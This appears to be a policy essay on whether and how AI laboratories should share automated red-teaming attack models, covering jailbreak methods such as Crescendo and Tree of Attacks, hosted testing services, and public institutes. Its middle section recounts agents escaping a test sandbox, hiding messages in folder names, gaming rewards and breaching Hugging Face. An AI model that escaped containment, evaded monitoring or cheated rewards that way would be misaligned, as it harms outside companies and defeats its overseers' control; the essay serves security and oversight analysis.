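There are many red-teaming tools for AI. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work at the security company Dreadnode, survey them and introduce their own in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*.

| Tool | Maker | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Conversations that build up to an attack, conversion between text, images, audio and video, and several ways to score answers |
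| garak | NVIDIA | Dozens of kinds of test, including tests for injections, bias and invented facts |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo | Tests that a developer writes in a settings file and can easily repeat |
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | A standard way to compare attacks and defences |
| CyberSecEval | Meta | Tests of a model's security |
| Counterfit | Microsoft | Attacks on older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers |
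| Dreadnode's agent | Dreadnode | An assistant that chooses and runs attacks from an open-source toolkit |

Most of these tools use attacks that researchers have already published. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning, one model writes several versions of a request, drops the unpromising ones and develops the rest. Crescendo starts with a harmless conversation and works towards a forbidden request. White-box methods search for odd strings of characters that push a model towards a harmful answer.

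With an older tool, the operator has to choose among these methods, write code and interpret the output. Dreadnode's agent does all three after the operator describes a goal in ordinary language. Its toolkit contains more than 45 attacks, 450 ways to transform a prompt (such as translation or role play) and 130 ways to score answers.

In Dreadnode's main test, one operator used the agent to run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 harmful or biased goals, and about 85% succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the attack methods Crescendo and a newer relative of Tree of Attacks succeeded every time, while requests in Base64, a simple text encoding, succeeded 75% of the time.

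This shows that automation can save a tester a lot of work, but it provides little evidence about attacks on the best models, because Llama Scout was a mid-sized model from April 2025. Nobody has formally compared the agent with expert human testers. Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked, so a flaw in its judgement could have affected the whole test. Establishing how public attackers perform against stronger targets requires measurements across many models.

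Dreadnode used Kimi 2.5 because better-aligned models sometimes refused to help. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model running the tests may interpret the operator's goal "as harmful" and decline to plan the attack. This happens particularly with sensitive subjects such as self-harm and chemical weapons. For example, someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user has to ask the attacking model for prompts that might produce such advice, and a better-aligned model may not write them.

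Large laboratories can avoid this problem. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions and has not had the usual training to refuse. Outsiders generally have to choose between a strong commercial model that may refuse and an open-weight model that refuses less but may be weaker. They can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, if they have the skill and the computers. Safety training on commercial models is meant to stop criminals, but it also widens the gap between laboratories and outside testers.

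Dheekonda argues that the techniques in his agent were already public, so the agent mainly changes who can use them and at what scale. He acknowledges that this also applies to attackers, who now need less programming skill. The argument is reasonable for a tool that packages known methods, but less convincing for GPT-Red, which found a type of attack its creators hadn't seen before.

### The precedent of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

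Computer security researchers have had this argument for decades. In 2003, the researcher HD Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of working attacks on known software flaws. Critics said it would help people who couldn't write the attacks themselves. Supporters replied that criminals were already trading such attacks, and that company managers often won't pay to fix a flaw until someone demonstrates it.

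Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, followed in 2012. It imitates an intruder already inside a network, so that a company can test whether its staff would notice. It can control infected computers, spread to others and disguise its traffic.

Both tools became standard among legitimate testers. Payment-card rules require many companies that handle card data to commission a test attack at least once a year, and testers commonly use Metasploit for these tests. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009 and kept offering a free version. This is good evidence that defenders use the tools, but there is no reliable count of the break-ins this use has prevented.

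The evidence of criminal use is easier to find. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers, found that Cobalt Strike and Metasploit accounted for about a quarter of the malicious control servers it identified in 2020. Proofpoint, another security company, reported that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose 161% between 2019 and 2020. Microsoft linked ransomware that relied on pirated copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. These figures don't show how many attacks would have happened without the tools, since the criminals might have used other ones.

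Cobalt Strike's makers sold it to customers they had screened, but criminals used stolen and pirated copies. Restricting sales therefore didn't contain the software once many customers had a copy.

Later efforts to limit the damage had some success. In 2023, Microsoft, a healthcare security group and Fortra, which by then owned Cobalt Strike, got a US court order against servers running pirated copies. In June 2024, police in several countries had 593 of 690 suspicious internet addresses taken offline within a week. In 2025, Fortra reported seeing 80% fewer unauthorised copies than two years earlier. This suggests that misuse can fall even after a leak, although the figure comes from the product's seller and some criminals had moved to other tools.

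Publishing an attack model is riskier than publishing a conventional hacking tool in two respects. Most of Metasploit's attacks use flaws that are already public and usually have a patch, whereas an attack model searches for new weaknesses, and fixing them may require months of training. Defenders can also recognise Cobalt Strike by traces it leaves on a network, but an attack model's output may be an ordinary-looking email that is different each time. On the other hand, anyone with a laptop can run Metasploit, while a model as large as GPT-5.5 needs expensive chips, so fewer criminals could run a published copy.

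### Degrees of release

A laboratory can share some of what it has learned about attacks without publishing the attack model. The ways of doing this differ in how much they help defenders and in whether the laboratory can stop sharing later.

| What the laboratory releases | Benefit to defenders | Benefit to attackers | Can it be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method | Large developers can build their own attacker | Well-funded groups can do the same | No |
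| Examples of attacks | Developers can test for known weaknesses | Anyone can copy the examples | No |
| Hosted use, on the laboratory's computers | Users can attack their own systems | Dishonest users can develop attacks until someone notices | Yes |
| Full weights | Anyone with enough computing power can test, train and study | The same, without supervision | No |

OpenAI has published the method and a few examples. The method is most useful to organisations that already have strong models and a lot of computing power. A rival laboratory could run the seven self-play steps on its own models, but a university group could probably manage only a small version.

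Examples of attacks take little effort to use, but they soon become outdated. Wallace and colleagues found that many attacks tailored to one defender failed on others, so a collection made for GPT-5.6 might be a poor test of another developer's model. Developers can still learn about a whole class of attack from examples. OpenAI's description of the fake chain of thought, for example, gives other companies something specific to look for.

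Even describing an attack can put users at risk. OpenAI described the attack once GPT-5.6 could resist it, but users of older models were still exposed. In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker first and allows time for a fix. OpenAI followed a similar practice when it reported the vending-machine weaknesses to Andon Labs. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that Dreadnode hadn't coordinated with Meta before publishing Llama Scout's harmful answers, which included malicious code and instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

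If a laboratory hosted the attacker, outsiders could run it but not copy it. The laboratory could check who they were, record what they did and cut off their access. Hosting would also protect the value of the underlying model. But a request to attack an email assistant looks much the same whether it comes from the assistant's developer or from someone who stole a copy of it, so the laboratory would need proof that the user owns the target.

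Publishing an attack model's full weights would give users the most freedom. A developer could run thousands of attacks without showing an unreleased model to a competitor, and researchers could study the attacker's weaknesses. But anyone could also remove the rules that limit the attacker to legitimate tests, and criminals could use it with no provider to suspend their accounts or record their attempts.

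A laboratory could wait to publish an attack model's weights until its newer models resist the attacks. OpenAI was already using newer attackers by September 2026, so GPT-Red may be becoming less valuable to it. Delayed release would give auditors a common, reproducible test, though perhaps an outdated one. It would still harm people who use old models, who are the least likely to benefit from a better test.

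### The breach of Hugging Face

The case for secrecy depends on a laboratory being able to contain the models it keeps in-house. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, escaped from a test environment and broke into another company. The research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI does not list GPT-Red among the models involved, but it had never intended to release the research model either, so the incident is a fair test of how much protection withholding a model provides.

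OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. The agents could install software through a package service called Artifactory, which had limited internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got out of the sandbox through this service.

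On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. By the end of the month, agents had got Artifactory to send internet requests for them, and they later shared the method on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. A security tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

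The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had found a new route to the internet and rebuilt the board by hiding messages in folder names.

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the incident. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed online. Agents then combined several flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

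Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted questions about liability and disclosure.

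No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program used a flaw to copy the original and earned a high reward. Some agents refused to join the July attack or objected to particular steps, but the rest continued.

OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, attempts to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had covered these tests.

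This matters for attack models because they also need fewer restrictions. GPT-Red would be useless if it refused to write attacks. Its usual task, sending text to simulated assistants, is less dangerous than breaking into computers. But it also has a terminal and can write programs, and a mistake in its test environment could send an attack to a real inbox. A well-isolated simulation can reduce this risk, but OpenAI's experience in July shows that it had trouble building one.

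Anthropic and Meta both reported similar problems in the following weeks, saying their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The UK AI Security Institute also had a serious incident during a test that July, so moving dangerous tests out of the laboratories doesn't automatically make the tests safe.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI began monitoring all training and evaluation in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of receiving a top-priority alert.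 The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

Critics argued that OpenAI's own rules should have required more. The company's safety policy calls for halting development when a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability, until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. Several experts thought the July models appeared to meet that description, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about this. In September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra in *Path to Astra* as the first model it had placed at that level. The disagreement is partly about vague wording, but outsiders had no way to test the July research model and settle it.

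The new controls also failed once. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

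By late October, OpenAI had moved its frontier training to offline environments (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). It then had its strongest models attack the barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is encouraging that OpenAI found these weaknesses itself, but less so that they existed three months after the breach. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release, so the company now treats containment as a continuing task.

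### Theft, leaks and insiders

Criminals could gain a model's skills if somebody stole its weights, even if the model never escaped. OpenAI's account of the July breach doesn't mention any copied weights, but the agents' access to internal secrets shows how far an intruder might get. Earlier in 2026, an attack through TanStack, a set of widely used software packages, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reports that the company found customer data was safe.

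An attacker may also be an employee who already has access to the company's systems. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Those files weren't model weights, which are much larger and easier to guard.

If an attack model were stolen, the public would be worse off than under either secrecy or publication, because criminals would have the model and small developers and auditors wouldn't. The laboratory could give defenders emergency access, but only if it noticed the theft, and they would still get the model later than the thieves. A laboratory that withholds an attack model therefore needs a plan for theft, including whom to warn and what to share. OpenAI hasn't published such a plan for GPT-Red.

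Publishing an attack model makes it available to anyone who wants it, so the risk that a secret model might be stolen doesn't make publication the better choice. It counts against giving copies of the weights to many trusted organisations. Each copy would give thieves another target, and if OpenAI struggled to secure its research systems, a ten-person auditing firm would probably find it harder. Letting outsiders use an attacker that stays on well-guarded computers avoids creating those extra copies.

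## The case for a shared testing service

A travel agency can learn whether its booking assistant obeys hidden instructions without owning GPT-Red, if someone else runs a strong attacker against the assistant and hands over the attacks that worked. A shared testing service would give outsiders only those attacks. The attacker would stay on guarded computers, and the operator could cut off a customer who misused the service.

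Anthropic already sells a product of this kind for ordinary software flaws. Claude Security scans a customer's code with Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding such flaws, and reports each one with a severity rating and a suggested fix. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as saying the product does this "without exposing the model itself". OpenAI has announced nothing similar for GPT-Red.

### Four ways to share an attacker

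In the purest version, a hosted service attacks whatever model a developer submits. A test might go like this:

1. The developer proves that it controls the target, then uploads the model or opens a connection to it.
2. The developer describes the agent's tools and sets the goals, such as getting the booking assistant to reveal a passport number. The service builds a simulation, so that no real customer is at risk.
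3. The attacker practises on the target, up to an agreed number of queries.
4. The service repeats each successful attack on a fresh run, to weed out lucky ones, and a person checks a sample of the judge's decisions.
5. The service returns the attacks that worked, with a record of what the agent did and how many tries each one took.
6. The developer fixes what it can, and the service tests again with new attacks.

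A shared testing service would be better for testing models than for hardening them. GPT-5.6 trained on many attacks from an attacker that kept learning as its targets improved. A developer that gets a report every few weeks can't reproduce that training. To come close, the service would have to connect its attacker to the developer's training system and run it for days or weeks, which would cost far more than a test.

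A laboratory could instead run its own attacker on other companies' models under contract. OpenAI has in effect done this once, when it used GPT-Red to attack Andon Labs' vending-machine agent and reported the weaknesses to the company. A contract would specify which goals the attacker may pursue, who may read the records, and when the laboratory deletes them. Two friendly companies can settle these terms informally. This design is the quickest to start because the laboratory already has the attacker, the computers and the staff, but the laboratory's customers would often be its competitors.

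Members can share a common pool of attack examples without giving anyone access to their models. Each member submits attacks that worked, with the date and the target. A custodian removes private data and duplicates, gives the affected developer time to respond, and then releases the attacks to members for training. The custodian also has to keep some attacks secret for testing, so that members aren't tested on attacks they have trained on. A pool costs little, but its attacks go out of date quickly. Many of GPT-Red's attacks on one defender failed on others, and a pool's value to a small developer depends on how well attacks transfer between models in general.

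The remaining design already exists as a business. Gray Swan, whose tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra appear in OpenAI's system cards, runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. It trains its own attack model on the contestants' strategies, then adapts that model to each client's rules and products. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page, advertises more than 15,000 human testers and comparisons with rival models. It also offers makers of open-weight models safety training that should be harder to remove after release.

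The designs differ most in who learns what:

| Design | What the operator sees | What the tested developer gets | What other developers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The target's replies, and its weights if the developer uploads them | The attacks that worked, with records | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
| Laboratory under contract | The same, inside a company that may be a rival | Whatever the contract promises | Nothing, apart from the laboratory itself |
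| Common pool | Every attack, but nobody's model | All the released attacks | The same attacks, and perhaps which models they beat |
| Commercial or crowdsourced tester | The target's replies, which contestants also see in a contest | Records, severity ratings and raw data on attempts | Scores, if the developer joins a comparison |

In none of these designs does the developer get the attacker's weights, its private reasoning or its failed drafts.

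Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a shared tester can be useful even to a rich laboratory. It showed a much smaller improvement over GPT-5.6 than OpenAI's own test did. It isn't clear how Gray Swan's attacker compares with GPT-Red, and a small developer would need to know that before paying for Gray Swan's as a substitute.

Industry bodies have pooled less of this work than one might expect. *What is Red Teaming?*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, contains four case studies, none of which describes a service for other developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each tested a model of their own. OpenAI used 41 outside specialists, and Google DeepMind used a language model that wrote about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 while preparing to use it in its own products, starting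 with Bing Chat. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes common benchmarks, comes closer to a shared service with AILuminate, a set of safety tests that it applies to many developers' models while keeping some of the prompts secret. But a fixed set of prompts doesn't adapt to the target, so AILuminate resembles the pool more than a shared GPT-Red.

### Who gets to use hacking models

Laboratories have more experience of sharing models that find flaws in ordinary software. Most of these programmes give outsiders conditional access to the model itself, which goes further than a testing service would. They still show whom a laboratory admits and how quickly it widens access.

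OpenAI vets users and then relaxes restrictions for those it approves. In April 2026 it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had passed its checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The model refuses approved defenders less often but still turns down requests that could lead to real harm, as OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* explains. Defenders needed this because many of them were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August.

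By then OpenAI had split its programme, Daybreak, into tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two of them. Daybreak Blue gives access to a general model without the guardrails that block legitimate defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking.

GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of these, went first to a small group within Daybreak Red. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that API requests must come from approved networks by default, and that OpenAI planned to admit the rest of the tier within weeks. An early campaign with the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

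On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. The launch partners were mostly very large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) also cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

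Anthropic chose participants by how many people depend on their software. This is sensible when places are scarce, but it gave small companies with obscure products little chance at first. AI testers also had to wait. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* lists safety testers among the groups the company meant to prioritise in later rounds. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, to which qualifying security professionals can apply.

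Anthropic expanded access to its model from about 50 organisations to an open application process in six months. This offers some hope that a laboratory will one day share an attack model. But Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry, since it expected other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to fix their software first. A laboratory whose own products already resist its attack model has less reason to hurry to help protect everyone else's products.

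### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic itself also used its models to search open-source software for flaws, and keeps a public ledger of the results. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been checking the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's November count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws therefore have a recorded fix.

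According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger grew from 26,153 to 37,966 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

Some of this gap comes from how Anthropic keeps the ledger. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no maintainer has seen. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, in a reply to VulnCheck, the ledger also covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco found in their own products and quietly repaired. VulnCheck's search of public records found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the 217 that the ledger marks as fixed. The true number of fixes is probably well above 217, but it would have to be many times higher to close the gap.

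The need for human review limits both Anthropic, which finds the flaws, and the maintainers who receive its reports. In October, Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In response, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans projects whose maintainers sign up. The maintainers get reports with proposed fixes, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026), but VulnCheck objects that they now have to do the checking. VulnCheck was able to examine 34 reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The maintainers had rejected 19, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed nine. This is a small sample from one project, but the acceptance rate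 is far below the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic's ledger gives for its reviewed findings.

Large companies struggle too. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in May to deal with the flaws Glasswing had found, and that the company had trouble fixing them fast enough.

A small AI developer could face a similar problem. Suppose a company with three engineers submits its email assistant and gets back 5,000 successful injections. Unlike the maintainers of curl, the engineers wouldn't have to repair each fault separately, because a single round of adversarial training could deal with many of the attacks together. But that training takes computing power and skill, and afterwards they have to check that the assistant still reads ordinary email properly. If they can't do the training, they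 are left with a vulnerable assistant and a detailed list of attacks that could be used to rob their customers.

A useful service would therefore group attacks that exploit the same weakness, list the most damaging first and suggest cheaper remedies where they exist. For example, the email assistant could ask its user before it sends a message to a new address. The service would also have to remove attacks wrongly counted as successful, which the automatic checks in GPT-Red's training sometimes let through. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* makes the general point about software: "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization."

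### Customers who attack other people's models

The most obvious way to abuse a testing service is to submit someone else's model. A criminal could build a website that forwards every message to a bank's chatbot, claim to have made the chatbot, and receive working attacks on the bank.

A service can make this harder by asking the customer to do something only the owner can do, such as adding a secret code to the chatbot's instructions so that it appears in a reply. It can also require an isolated test copy, which the bank's developer could supply but the criminal usually couldn't. Approved networks and identity checks, like those for GPT-6 Cyber, would make fraud riskier.

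OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits of its assigned task. When given a hard task surrounded by easy but forbidden targets, it went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This training gives good protection against a model that exceeds its assignment, but none against a customer who lies about what the assignment is.

Proof of ownership also helps little when many products share a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, build a simple assistant on it and honestly claim to own the assistant. Attacks that work on that assistant may also work on thousands of other products. In these cases the service could send the full attacks to the maker of the underlying model first, and give the customer only a summary until the maker has had time to respond. This is slower and will annoy honest customers, but security researchers already do something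 similar with flaws in shared software.

A customer might also use the service to copy the attacker, by collecting enough of its attacks to train another model to imitate them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, treat such copying as a medium risk whenever outsiders can query a model. One of their remedies is a contract that forbids customers from logging outputs for that purpose. A testing service could hardly forbid customers from keeping the attacks, since they need them for training. It could limit the number of attacks each customer receives, or do the adversarial training itself and return a hardened model, but then the developer would have to hand over its weights.

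### Unreleased weights

Handing over weights is a serious step for a developer whose model isn't public yet, because the weights can leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues use this as an example of accidental exposure.

Their framework matches types of access with types of risk, and it draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. They rate the risk of model theft as high when a tester can read the model's internals and medium when the tester can only send queries. This suggests that a testing service should leave the target on the developer's own computers and connect the attacker from outside. The tests might lose only a little quality, since GPT-Red works without access to its targets' weights.

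Where the service does need the weights, Hurel and colleagues recommend computing environments that nobody can export data from, login details that expire automatically, and a security check of the tester before the work begins. They also consider test results highly prone to accidental exposure. A testing service would hold working attacks on dozens of companies' products, so a thief who got into its records would learn more than one who broke into any single customer. The service should therefore delete the attacks soon after delivering them.

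The framework has two limits here. Google gave the project financial support, and the framework covers only closed models. It gives no guidance for open-weight developers, who need secrecy before release but have no weights to protect afterwards.

### One attacker for everyone

If every developer hardens its model against the same attacker, the models may all end up with the same weaknesses. GPT-Red trained less on images and long conversations, so models hardened against it might become very good at ignoring malicious instructions in emails but remain vulnerable to them in photographs. A criminal who found such a gap could exploit it in nearly every developer's model.

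OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders to keep it from settling on a few tricks. A service could do the reverse and keep several attackers, built from different base models by different teams. It should reserve one of them for testing and never train with it, so that it always has an independent test. Contests like Gray Swan's would also help, since people notice things that no attack model has learned to try.

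I would not give this risk much weight for small developers, whose realistic alternative is a free scanner or nothing. Sharing one strong attacker leaves ten companies with a common weakness, but if each ran a few dozen published attacks instead, they would probably have that weakness and many others. The risk is a much stronger objection to large laboratories giving up their own attackers to save money.

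### Rivals and owners

A developer that lets OpenAI attack its unreleased agent tells a competitor what the agent can do, roughly when it will launch and where it is weak. OpenAI would still know these things even if it never misused them. OpenAI would also decide whose tests come first.

One remedy is to put another company between the laboratory and the customer, as OpenAI's partner programme for software security already allows. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved security vendors can use OpenAI's model in the services they sell. Under what OpenAI calls managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives only the results. The customer then has to trust the partner, which is easier if the partner doesn't build AI models. The attacker still runs on the laboratory's computers and processes the target's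 replies there, so the contract would have to bar the laboratory's staff from seeing the records.

Anthropic suggested in its Glasswing announcement that an independent body of companies and public organisations might be best placed to run large security projects of this kind in the medium term. To use attack models, such a body would need either a copy of a laboratory's attacker and the security to protect it, or the money to train its own.

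An independent tester may not stay independent. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes one of the most popular free tools for testing AI applications. Developers who compete with OpenAI had been using the tool to look for weaknesses in their own products. Because Promptfoo's code is open source, they can keep and modify the version they have. Customers of a hosted attacker would not have this option, because the service is designed so that they never hold a copy.

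A developer could reduce the damage through a contract that requires the tester to delete the developer's data before any sale and lets the developer leave if a competitor takes over. Customers could also own the service jointly, or a foundation could own it, so that no laboratory could buy it. Either form of ownership makes it harder to raise money, which the service will need to pay its large computing bills.

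A tester's independence can also weaken without a sale. Gray Swan tests the models of large laboratories and also sells safety training to developers, which creates a conflict of interest similar to that of an accountant who audits a company and also sells it advice. There is no evidence that this has distorted Gray Swan's results, and the 27.0% it reported for GPT-5.6 was not a flattering result for its client. A buyer should still ask for the raw data on every attempt, which Gray Swan says it supplies.

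### Chinese developers

A service run by an American laboratory would probably turn away some of the developers whose models most need testing. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in China, and Anthropic also refuses Chinese-controlled companies based elsewhere. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement describes hacking abilities as one more reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

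The concerns behind excluding Chinese developers are reasonable. A company that receives thousands of strong attacks on its own model could study them, try them on American models or pass them to its government. The laboratory would have little recourse if a customer in another jurisdiction broke the contract.

But Chinese models also have users outside China. Staff at Hugging Face, an American company, analysed the July breach with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If GLM-5.2 follows instructions hidden in a log file, that is a problem for Hugging Face and its customers.

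A service doesn't need a Chinese developer's cooperation to test a model that anyone can download. An American or European company that relies on the model could submit it, train a hardened version and publish that version, without sending the attacks to anyone in China. The company would have to pay for work that the developer would otherwise fund, and someone would have to repeat the work for each new release. The original developer could also learn from the hardened version. Still, this approach would protect more people than leaving the model untested. A service based in a country on reasonable terms with both the American and Chinese governments could deal with the developers directly, but it would first have to obtain an attacker, and no American laboratory is likely to lend it one.

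### Cost

Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of what a strong attacker might cost to run. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. If one attempt at an attack involves reading 20,000 tokens and writing 4,000, it costs $1. A test of 1,000 scenarios with 15 attempts each would then cost $15,000, and a million attempts for adversarial training would cost $1 million. My token counts are guesses, and the figures leave out the cost of running the target, but the training would cost about 67 times as much as the test whatever the cost per attempt. Many small companies could pay for a test of this size once or twice a year, but few could pay for the training.

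Laboratories have subsidised the software programmes heavily. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing. It later committed a further $35 million for groups that help secure open-source projects (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. A small fraction of these sums would pay for thousands of tests of AI agents.

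Credits, however, can be spent only on the donor's own models, so a service that relied on them would find it hard to use attackers from several companies. The donor could also end the scheme at any time. Fees that rise with a customer's size would be steadier, and public money is another possibility. Whoever pays should set aside part of the budget for retraining the models that fail, because Glasswing's record suggests that raising money to find flaws is easier than getting the labour to fix them.

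## The case for attack models held by public institutes

A public institute could use taxpayer money to run a strong attacker against the models that people in its country use, whoever made them, and send the attacks that work to the developers. No AI company could buy the institute. It could own the attack model or borrow one from a laboratory.

Supporters of having public institutes hold attack models mainly value the institutes' independence. An institute sells neither models nor safety training, so it has no commercial reason to make a developer look better or worse than it is. A legislature can give it the power to demand access, which private testers lack. Its staff can hold security clearances and consult intelligence agencies, which helps them judge whether weapon instructions produced by a jailbreak would work. The institute can also offer free testing to small developers, such as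 a two-person company with an email assistant.

No existing institute has all these advantages. Britain's institute has skilled staff and good contacts but works by agreement with the companies. The EU's AI Office has legal powers but much less testing experience.

### What the institutes have now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped of the public institutes. The government gave its forerunner £100 million in 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff, according to its blog. Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under its agreement with Anthropic, it tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's release.

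The institute both develops and runs attacks. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. One of its teams attacks the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. The institute also gives away Inspect, a framework for testing models, along with tools for isolating agents and analysing records of their actions.

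The institute's access is unusually good. For a study of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, its researchers read the models' full written reasoning, which ordinary customers don't see, and ran them without the filters that normally block hacking requests. But the models were still trained to refuse such requests, so this access falls short of a "helpful-only" version. No laboratory has announced that it lends the institute the automated attacker it uses itself.

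The institute's work on GPT-5.6 shows what it can do without its own attack model. According to OpenAI's system card, the institute tested the model's alignment, tested how easily people can monitor it, and attacked its safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks in every round, despite OpenAI's own very large search. OpenAI's policy is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, block it and test again.

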